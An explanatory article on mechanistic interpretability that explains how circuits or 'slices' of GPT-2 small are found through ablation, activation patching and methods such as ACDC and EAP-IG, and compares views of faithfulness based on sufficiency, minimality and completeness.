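# When a subgraph faithfully represents what a language model computed

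## The model as a graph and the slice cut from it

A large language model produces each word of its output through a very long chain of arithmetic that nobody can read directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe this arithmetic in terms people can follow. One of its standard methods is to select a few dozen or a few hundred parts of the computation, draw the connections between them, and offer the resulting diagram as the explanation of how the model reached a particular output. Researchers usually call such a diagram a circuit. "Slice" means the same thing, and makes it clearer that the diagram is cut from a much larger computation.

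A slice is faithful if it represents what the model did. Researchers disagree about what that requires, mostly because a slice can give the right output while leaving out parts that the full model also used. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the slice is cut from and how researchers test a part of a model by switching it off.

### From transformer to graph

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

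*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The example here is the version in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), where the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the right next token is "John". Both papers study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards and that researchers have sliced more often than any other.

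GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of the information there. At the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, a head might put most of its weight on "John" and so bring information about that name to that position. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

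What ties these components together is the residual stream, a long list of numbers at each position. The list starts as the token's embedding, which encodes the word and its place in the text. Every head and every MLP layer takes the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Nothing overwrites the list. The view of the stream as a shared channel goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer $\ell$ as

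$$h_{\ell} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step (layer normalisation) that comes before each component reads the stream. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat that step as roughly a single scaling factor.

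Because the stream is a sum, the input of any later component splits into separate contributions, one from each component before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the components, the input embedding and the output logits, and each contribution is an edge from the component that made it to a component that reads it. For example, a head in the second layer has a direct edge to a head in the twelfth. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the software does not compute these long connections one by one. Researchers can draw them because the stream is additive, but doing so is a choice about how to represent it.

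The graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, made up of 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input embedding and the output. Each head has three inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Khadka's graph counts the edges into each of these inputs separately. A head in the first layer can receive only the embedding, while a head in the twelfth can receive the embedding and the output of 143 earlier components. Across the model, the heads have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLP layers 1,014 and the output 157, for a total of 32,491. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give the same total in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. If each head had a single input, the same model would have 11,611 edges, so the size of the graph depends partly on how the inputs are counted.

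A slice is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. It may contain many paths, each a single chain of edges from input to logits. Any subset of the graph's 32,491 edges is a candidate, so there are far too many candidates to try one by one.

### Four choices before the search

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that several earlier studies had followed without stating it. Most of the workflow comes before the search for a slice, when researchers choose a set of prompts, an output to explain, a unit in which to cut the graph, and a size, set either explicitly or through a threshold. Each choice limits what the slice can explain.

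Some studies cut a slice for one prompt, and others for a whole task. For a task, researchers average each component's or edge's importance over many prompts to reduce noise from any single example. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Researchers claim more when they cut a slice for a task, because it has to hold for a capability and not just for one event.

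The output to explain is usually narrower than everything the model predicts. For the drink sentence, it is commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Yet the right name got a probability of only 49% on average, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, perhaps because other words are sometimes more probable than both names. These numbers are compatible because they measure different outputs. A slice that accounts for the model's preference for John over Mary may leave out whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

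The logit difference is popular partly because each component contributes a definite amount to it. Components add their results to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of the stream, apart from rescaling. If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do. Probabilities lack this property. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Researchers still use probabilities when many tokens count as right. For subject-verb agreement, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, subtract the total probability of all plural verbs from that of all singular verbs.

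Researchers also have to choose what unit each node represents. Whole components are the most common choice, and a study can refine them by treating each head at each token position as its own node, as Wang and colleagues did. Individual neurons are finer still, but a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes its role in a slice hard to interpret. Many researchers have therefore turned to learned features. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, often a direction in the space of activations (the values that components output on a given prompt), that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few such patterns; one kind, the transcoder, imitates the MLP layers themselves. Features are easier to interpret than heads, though Barez and colleagues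 warn that a feature found for a concept may be only one of several ways in which the model represents it. A slice can also consist of pieces of the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced.

The size of the slice is the choice researchers justify least, and nothing in the model determines it. In the automated search of Conmy and colleagues, the researcher sets a threshold, and the program deletes every edge whose removal changes the output by less than that. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the search kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues instead look for slices with 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650, that keep at least 85% of the model's performance (the share kept is the faithfulness score). Heimersheim and Nanda weigh performance against size, and are more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of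 the components than by 90% from 10%.

### The same question about ordinary programs

Mark Weiser addressed an earlier version of this problem in his 1979 doctoral thesis, which defined a program slice as the set of statements that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. If a loop computes both a sum and a product, and a programmer wants to know why the sum is wrong, the slice for the sum leaves out every line that only concerns the product. Weiser's slice is static, so it covers every input the program might receive. In 1988 Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced dynamic slicing, which keeps only the statements that affected the variable in one particular run. If the program took one branch of an "if" statement in that run, the slice omits the other branch. A slice of a language model for a single prompt resembles a dynamic slice, and a slice for a task is somewhat closer to a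 static one. Weiser could trace dependencies backwards and discard whatever had no connection to the variable, but this doesn't work for a transformer. Every component has an edge to every later one, so tracing back from the output returns more or less the entire model. Researchers therefore intervene on parts of the model to measure how much each one matters.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching off a component or an edge by replacing the value it passes on, then letting the rest of the model run. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the usual level of a signal. They instead used an average over other prompts. Ordinary sentences of the task all repeat a name, so their average would still carry the information that some name occurs twice. To remove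 that information, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

A third option is to use the component's value from one other prompt. This is called activation patching, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The three runs for the drink sentence are as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which ends "Mary gave a drink to", and save the activations. The model favours "John".
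2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which is identical except that it ends "John gave a drink to". Now the model favours "Mary".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component the activation it had in the clean run, and see how far the output moves back towards "John".

To put the result on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the movement by the whole distance between the first two runs:

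$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" in each run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the single component brought the clean behaviour back completely.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects which components it finds. In the pair above, both sentences call for a name, so patching misses a component that raises the logits of all names. If the corrupted prompt ends with "Alice gave a drink to" instead, no name occurs twice, and the comparison picks up the components that detect repetition. If it begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", the right answer changes from John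 to Mary but stays in first position, so the comparison picks up components that depend on which name is the answer and misses those that depend only on its position.

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it, which can obscure which connections carry the effect. Suppose that patching head A changes the output, and that a later head B reads from A. A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads the same signal and strengthens or dampens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases. To tell them apart, researchers patch an edge, changing what A passes to one later component and leaving A's other connections alone.

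The same device allows a whole slice to run by itself. Hanna and colleagues feed the model the clean prompt and set the input of each component $v$ to

$$\sum_{u}\left[\,i_{uv}\,z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all components $u$ with an edge to $v$. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it is equivalent to running the corrupted one. One detail is easy to miss. The value $z_u$ is generally not what $u$ produced in the untouched clean run, because in the current run $u$ may itself have received corrupted inputs. A slice has to build up its signal from the parts it contains.

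### Removing and restoring

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying corrupted values into a clean run removes part of an intact computation and shows whether the behaviour needs that part. Copying clean values into a corrupted run, as in the three steps above, restores part of an ablated computation and shows whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first "noising" and the second "denoising", and they insist that the two are not symmetric.

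Their argument uses logic gates. If an output requires two components at once, as in an AND gate, removing either one destroys the output, so removal finds both, but restoring only one does not bring the output back. If either component is enough, as in an OR gate, restoring either one brings the output back, but removing only one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Transformers contain both arrangements, for example where a later head depends on an earlier one, or where two heads do the same job in parallel.

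Removal and restoration also differ in how much of a multi-step computation they identify. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Removal identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while restoration identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. So when a restoration succeeds, the researcher has found a point that the relevant information passes through, but may still know very little about how it got there.

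### An illustration with four components

A made-up model small enough to check by hand shows how far single tests can mislead. It is an illustration only, and stands for no real network. Four components A, B, C and D are each either on (1) or off (0), and the output is

$$y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$$

A and B each deliver the right answer, and having both on has the same effect as having one on. C pushes a wrong answer, which lowers the output $y$, but C has no effect while D is on. One can read $y$ as a logit difference that is positive when the right answer has the higher logit. With all four components on, $y = 4$, and with all four off, $y = 0$.

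| Component | Its role | $y$ when it alone is off | $y$ when it alone is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | delivers the answer | 4 | 4 |
| B | delivers the answer | 4 | 4 |
| C | pushes a wrong answer | 4 | −3 |
| D | suppresses C | 1 | 0 |

Switching off A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the answer. Switching off C doesn't change it either, because D was already cancelling C. Only switching off D has an effect: C is no longer cancelled, and the output falls from 4 to 1. A researcher who ranks the components by single removals will therefore put D first, with the other three tied at zero. But D doesn't supply the answer, and a slice containing only D outputs 0, the same as the model with everything off.

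Restoring the components one at a time gives nearly the opposite ranking. A and B each bring the output back to 4, while C lowers it to −3. Restoring D, the only component whose removal mattered, has no effect.

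## First view: the slice reproduces the output on its own

Removing and restoring components one at a time gave conflicting rankings. Researchers can avoid this by testing the slice as a whole. They ablate everything outside it, run the model, and check whether it still produces the output. On the first view, passing this test is enough to make a slice faithful.

The best argument for this view is that a slice that can't reproduce the model's output is hardly worth studying. Researchers study a small part of a model to learn about the whole, and Hanna and colleagues point out that a slice that behaves differently from the model can mislead them. Researchers can also easily invent a plausible story about what a part does. A head that puts most of its weight on "John" looks like the head that supplies "John", but it might write something that no later component uses. If a slice built around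 that head can't produce "John" with everything else ablated, the story is wrong or at least incomplete. Researchers also don't need to know the right mechanism beforehand, so they can apply this test to tasks that nobody has analysed before.

The result is a single number, the faithfulness score:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F$ is the average performance on the chosen output, such as the logit difference. $F(M)$ is the value for the full model, $F(C)$ is the value with everything outside slice $C$ ablated, and $F(\varnothing)$ is the baseline, with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the slice does no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 (or 100%) means it does as well as the model.

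Dividing by the full range lets researchers compare slices of any size and for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on indirect objects, with a baseline of 0.03. For subject-verb agreement, they measured a difference in probabilities, which was 0.16 for the full model and −0.16 for the baseline. An agreement slice that reaches 0.10 scores 81%, and an indirect object slice would need a logit difference of about 3.1 for the same score.

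Researchers still use this score regularly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 small and three newer models with three to four billion parameters, and picks the smallest slice found that reaches 85%. Some researchers replace $F$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Khadka scores a slice as $1 - KL/KL_{\text{cut}}$, where $KL$ is the divergence between the predictions of the slice and the model, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when every edge is ablated. This version covers the whole vocabulary, not just two names.

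### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found the best-known slice of this kind by hand, for indirect object identification. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Most of these heads matter only at one or two positions in the sentence, so the slice contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the main heads work in three steps.

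1. At the second "Mary", duplicate token heads attend to the first "Mary" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads deliver the same information by a longer route, with the help of previous token heads, which note at each position which word came just before it. These three classes have nine heads in total.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Mary) attend to the second "Mary". They pick up the record made there and alter the queries of the heads in step 3, so that those heads attend less to "Mary".
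3. Three name mover heads, also at the final "to", attend mostly to "John" and raise its logit.

Two negative name movers do the reverse of step 3 and lower the logit of the name they attend to. The last eight heads are backups that take over when researchers ablate the name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. To check whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

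With all the other heads ablated, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the slice recovers 87% of it. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline, but the baseline on this task is probably close to zero, so subtracting it would make little difference. However, they ablated only heads and left every MLP layer in place. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 87% depends on both the slice's 26 heads and a set of MLPs whose role the slice doesn't explain.

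The slice also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence instead mentioned the subject a third time, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the slice, but an invented explanation of the heads would have been unlikely to lead to them.

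### Minimality

The whole model always scores 100%, so a high score means little unless the slice is also small. This view therefore pairs the score with minimality, the requirement that a slice contain no unnecessary parts.

In the four-component example, where $y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$, the full model outputs 4 and the baseline is 0. The slices {A} and {B} each output 4, so they score 100%. {A, B} and {A, C, D} also score 100%, but they aren't minimal, because both contain parts that can be removed without changing the output. {A, C} scores only 25%, because C subtracts 3 when D is absent. On the first view, {A} and {B} are both faithful slices, with no reason to prefer either. Its defenders see no conflict in this, since either component is enough to produce the output.

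Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish a minimal slice, which contains no smaller working slice, from a minimum slice, which is the smallest working slice anywhere in the network. A minimal slice can be much larger than another working slice made of entirely different parts.

Testing parts one at a time doesn't show that a slice is minimal. Niels and Iván, from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give an example in which node A does the whole task while two other nodes always output −1 and +1. Removing either constant alone makes the sum wrong, so all three nodes appear necessary. But the constants cancel each other, so both can be removed together, leaving only A.

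Wang and colleagues used a looser criterion. They kept a head if it mattered once some set of other heads was removed. With such a set removed, each head in their slice changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. By this criterion {A, B} counts as minimal, because A matters once B is gone. Wang and colleagues wanted redundant heads in their slice, though sufficiency alone doesn't require them.

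### Why nobody can try every slice

An exhaustive search for the smallest slice with a given score would require scoring every slice. GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ slices, a number with 9,781 digits.

Adolfi and colleagues studied whether a clever algorithm could avoid most of the work, and their results are mostly discouraging. In one of their problems, the algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit, and has to find a slice within the limit that gives the same output as the network. They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. For many of the problems they studied, even guaranteeing an approximation to the best answer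 is intractable.

These results apply to multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts, not to whole transformers. They are also worst-case results. They show that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but trained language models might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is still informative, and cite experiments in which existing search methods gave inconsistent or unfaithful slices.

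They also show that an easier goal, finding a quasi-minimal slice, is feasible. Such a slice reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may also contain superfluous ones. A simple way to find one is to delete neurons in some order until the output changes, then restore the last one deleted. This guarantee is much weaker than minimality, but the methods researchers use on language models generally offer no guarantee.

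### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search method by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and uses KL divergence to measure how much further each patch moves the prediction from the full model's. It permanently removes any edge whose effect is below a set threshold, then continues with the smaller graph.

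On the greater-than task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC recovered all five types of component that earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC fails at some settings, and that in one case the order it tested edges in changed the result.

The four-component example shows that the order of testing can change the result. Suppose that a search of this kind tests A, B, D and C in turn, and deletes each component whose removal changes the output by less than 0.5. Deleting A has no effect, so the search removes it. It keeps B, because deleting B would now bring the output to 0, and it keeps D, because C would otherwise lower the output to 1. Deleting C then has no effect, so the search removes C and returns {B, D}. D no longer does anything in this result, because it acted only on C. Testing C before D would have given {B}, and also testing B before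 A would have given {A}.

The threshold also limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total. Thousands of deletions just under the threshold can add up, so researchers have to score the finished slice and, if the total damage is too large, try again with a lower threshold.

Compute is the bigger obstacle. ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this may be infeasible for extremely large models.

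### Estimating the same effects from gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when some internal value changes slightly. One backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all edges at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses them to estimate what would happen if a researcher patched each edge separately. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in $F$ is

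$$\Delta F_{uv} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v F$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v F$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. In words, the estimate is the size of the change on the edge times the sensitivity of the output to that change. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute size of the estimate and keeps the top ones.

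Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found a slice by hand. On two of the three, EAP was better at distinguishing the edges of that slice from the rest. This is surprising because its estimates are poor, explaining only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. Syed and colleagues traced the largest errors to edges whose effect levels off as the corruption increases, so the initial slope overestimates the full effect. They recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what remains.

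EAP can also make the opposite error and miss an edge that matters. If the output is flat around the clean value and drops only further away, the gradient at the clean value is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. When the metric is KL divergence from the full model, this happens to every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

Hanna and colleagues therefore take the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average the results. Their method is called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

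$$\Delta F_{uv} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_v F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{k}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the model runs on blends of the two. Five steps ($k=5$) were enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

The four-component example illustrates the difference if its switches can take values between 0 and 1. With everything fully on, the gradients are 3 for D, 0 for C, and 2 each for A and B (splitting the tie between them evenly). D ranks first and C appears to have no effect, much as in the single removals. Averaging the gradients over the whole path from off to on gives 2 each for A and B, 1.5 for D and −1.5 for C. A and B now rank first, and C appears to work against the answer.

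Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG's slices generally scored as well as EAP's or better. The gap was largest where EAP missed something essential. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's slices were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP left out the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP. Neither method is reliable on every task. On the indirect-object task, slices chosen by actual patching soon scored above 80%, but EAP's and EAP-IG's slices levelled off at around 60% when the two methods used the logit difference.

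These experiments also provide some of the best evidence for the first view, because they show that a slice can contain most of the right parts and still fail. Syed and colleagues had judged their slices by overlap with slices found by hand. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP slice that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the indirect object circuit, and it scored 0%. The corresponding slice for greater-than scored 51%. They also ran each task's slice on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and score were strongly correlated (0.86), since slices with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded. But moderate overlap predicted scores poorly. The slice for naming a capital's country and the slice for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" gems) had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in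 either). The category slice scored 61% on the capitals task, but the capitals slice scored only 20% on the category task. Overlap counts every part equally, even though a few edges can decide whether a slice works.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP both evaluate edges individually. Another approach adjusts all the edges together by replacing each on-off switch with a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that blends the clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent, which is also used to train the models, adjusts the masks to keep the prediction close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0. The program then rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this type, subnetwork probing, which puts masks on components. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues put them on edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with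 Edge Pruning*, arguing that existing methods relied on either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations.

All these methods start from scratch for each new task. Khadka's MechRL (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single program, the policy, to prune graphs across tasks. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. It removes edges in batches, or removes all the edges leaving one component, and it also determines when to stop. Training rewards smaller slices and heavily penalizes a score below a target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks in GPT-2 small, then tested it on seven tasks not used in that training. After brief further training on each of the seven, its slices scored between 0.89 and 0.995 with 290 to 700 edges.

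The table compares the three methods on some of the tasks. Each entry gives the number of edges in the slice, with the slice's KL-based score in brackets. The target score was at least 0.9, which some slices didn't reach.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Python documentation | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
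| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country-capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest slice on nine of the ten tasks Khadka compared, but needed between 3,400 and 20,000 model runs per task. MechRL needed about 2,500 per task, plus about 600,000 for its original training and 40,000 for each extra round. Khadka doesn't claim that MechRL needs fewer runs overall. The notable result is that a pruning procedure learned on some tasks carries over to others. The policy also didn't just repeat the ranking it started from. Choosing the same number of edges by EAP-IG score alone would have left out 30–50% of the edges in its slices.

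Khadka ran two checks that make the high scores more convincing. Random slices of the same size scored about 0, so size alone doesn't explain the result. When Khadka removed only the slice from the full model, the score also fell to about 0. This second check tests more than sufficiency, and {A} would fail it because the model without A still outputs 4.

Scores are less useful for choosing between two good candidates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods 30 times per task and compared pairs of slices of the same size from the same method. In one set of comparisons, the slice with the better KL-based score had the worse held-out performance in 13% of pairs for a learned mask, 16% for EAP, 21% for ACDC and 24% for EAP-IG. Picking at random would be wrong half the time, so the score carries some information, but a small difference in score is weak evidence that one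 slice is better than another. Scores also depend on the type of ablation, which weakens that evidence further.

### What the score leaves out

The main objection to the first view is that a slice can score well because it omits components that oppose the answer. The negative name movers lower the logit difference, so leaving them out tends to raise a slice's result. Wang and colleagues built a simpler slice without the negative or backup heads, and it scored about as well as their full one. A slice's output can even exceed the model's. If D were permanently missing from the four-component model, C would be unopposed and the model would output 1, but the slice {A} would still output 4, for a score of 400%.

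Hanna and colleagues found that, on the word-category task, a slice of 2,000 edges from EAP-IG matched the full model's performance, while none of the slices based on actual patching did. They warn that the EAP-IG slice may have done so by missing important heads that lower performance. To reduce this risk, they rank edges by the absolute size of their effects, so that large negative effects count as much as large positive ones.

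Defenders of this view can fix part of the problem by changing the measure. Wang and colleagues use the absolute gap between slice and model, so a slice that overshoots by 0.5 scores as badly as one that falls short by 0.5. The KL-based score can't exceed 1, and it falls whenever the slice's predictions differ from the model's in either direction.

Neither measure helps when the opposing parts cancel each other. In the original example, with D present, C and D together contribute nothing to the output, and {A} matches the model exactly. No score that compares only these two outputs can detect that B, C and D are missing. The defenders reply that they never claimed otherwise. A score of 100% for {A} means only that A is sufficient for the output when everything else is ablated. B may still have been active, and parts of the model may have pushed towards a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues,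 who rely on the score more than most, acknowledge that it can't guarantee that a slice includes every important component, and that many different slices may reach the same score.

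## Second view: the slice includes parallel and backup mechanisms

In the four-component model, the slice {A} scores 100%, although another component, B, produces the same answer. On the second view, {A} is unfaithful because it omits B. A faithful slice has to include every mechanism that can produce the output, even if the model would produce the same output without it.

One argument for this view is that leaving out a parallel or backup mechanism misdescribes the model. Someone who reads {A} as the explanation will conclude that the answer comes only from A, when it comes from two places. The other argument is that the omission can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a developer finds the slice with which a model recites a private phone number and disables it, expecting the model to stop. The model will keep reciting the number if it has a second route to it. A high faithfulness score doesn't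 rule this out, because it is measured by running the slice with the rest of the model switched off, while the developer switches off the slice and leaves the rest running.

### The backup name movers

In their work on indirect objects, Wang and colleagues found three name mover heads, which write the correct name directly into the output. To check whether they had missed any others, they removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

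They then remeasured how much each remaining head contributed directly to the logits. Heads that had previously added a little to the right name's logit now contributed the most. Of the two negative name movers, which normally lower that logit, one lowered it less and the other now raised it. Both changes helped compensate for the removed heads.

Wang and colleagues added eight of the newly important heads to their slice as backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to the subject, which is the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were a by-product of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one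 of them.

### Completeness

The backups led Wang and colleagues to propose completeness as a second requirement. Let $C$ be the slice, $M$ the full model, and $F$ the average logit difference. For every subset $K$ of the slice, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In words, remove the same parts from the slice and from the model, and the two should still agree.

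Their example is a model with two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to produce the output. The slice $C_1$ performs as well as the model. But if $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, removing it from both leaves nothing of the slice, while the model performs as before because it still has $C_2$. This difference in performance shows that the slice omits $C_2$.

The table shows the test applied to five slices of the four-component model, $y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$. For each slice, it lists a removal that produces the largest gap.

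| Slice | Removed from both | Slice's output | Model's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| {A, D} | A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| {A, B, D} | D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| {A, B} | nothing, or any part | same as model | same as slice | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | nothing, or any part | same as model | same as slice | 0 |

{A} and {A, D} fail because they leave out B. {A, B, D} fails because it leaves out C, which lowers the model's output when D is removed. The full set {A, B, C, D} passes, as a full model always does.

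{A, B} also passes, which is more awkward. It leaves out C and D, but the test only removes parts that belong to the slice, so C and D stay in the model throughout and cancel each other. Adding D to this complete slice makes it incomplete, even though D does affect the model's behaviour.

Niels and Iván raise the same difficulty in general terms. The definition covers the effect of removing parts from the slice, but not whether adding something would improve it. Removing a part can even make an incomplete slice complete. They also point out that when $K$ is empty, the test is the same comparison of slice and model as in the first view, so a slice that performs badly counts as incomplete whatever the reason. The completeness test is good at finding an omitted alternative to something in the slice, but it can miss mechanisms outside the slice that cancel each other. Finding those requires removing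 parts outside the slice as well.

### Which parts to remove

A slice of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a slice of 1,000 edges has $2^{1000}$, which is too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled $K$ in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, because the model might have replacements for a class that were missing from the slice. Finally, they ran a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time, each time choosing from a random handful the head that made the gap largest.

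The gaps were small for random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues knew from these gaps that their slice was incomplete, but they could not say what the mixed subsets had in common or what the slice was missing.

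They ran the same tests on the simpler slice without backup or negative heads, which had scored about as well as the full slice before any heads were removed. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to make the model do much better than the simpler slice. Under greedy search, both slices failed about equally badly. Adding the backup and negative heads fixed the failures a researcher would think to look for, but not the ones greedy search found.

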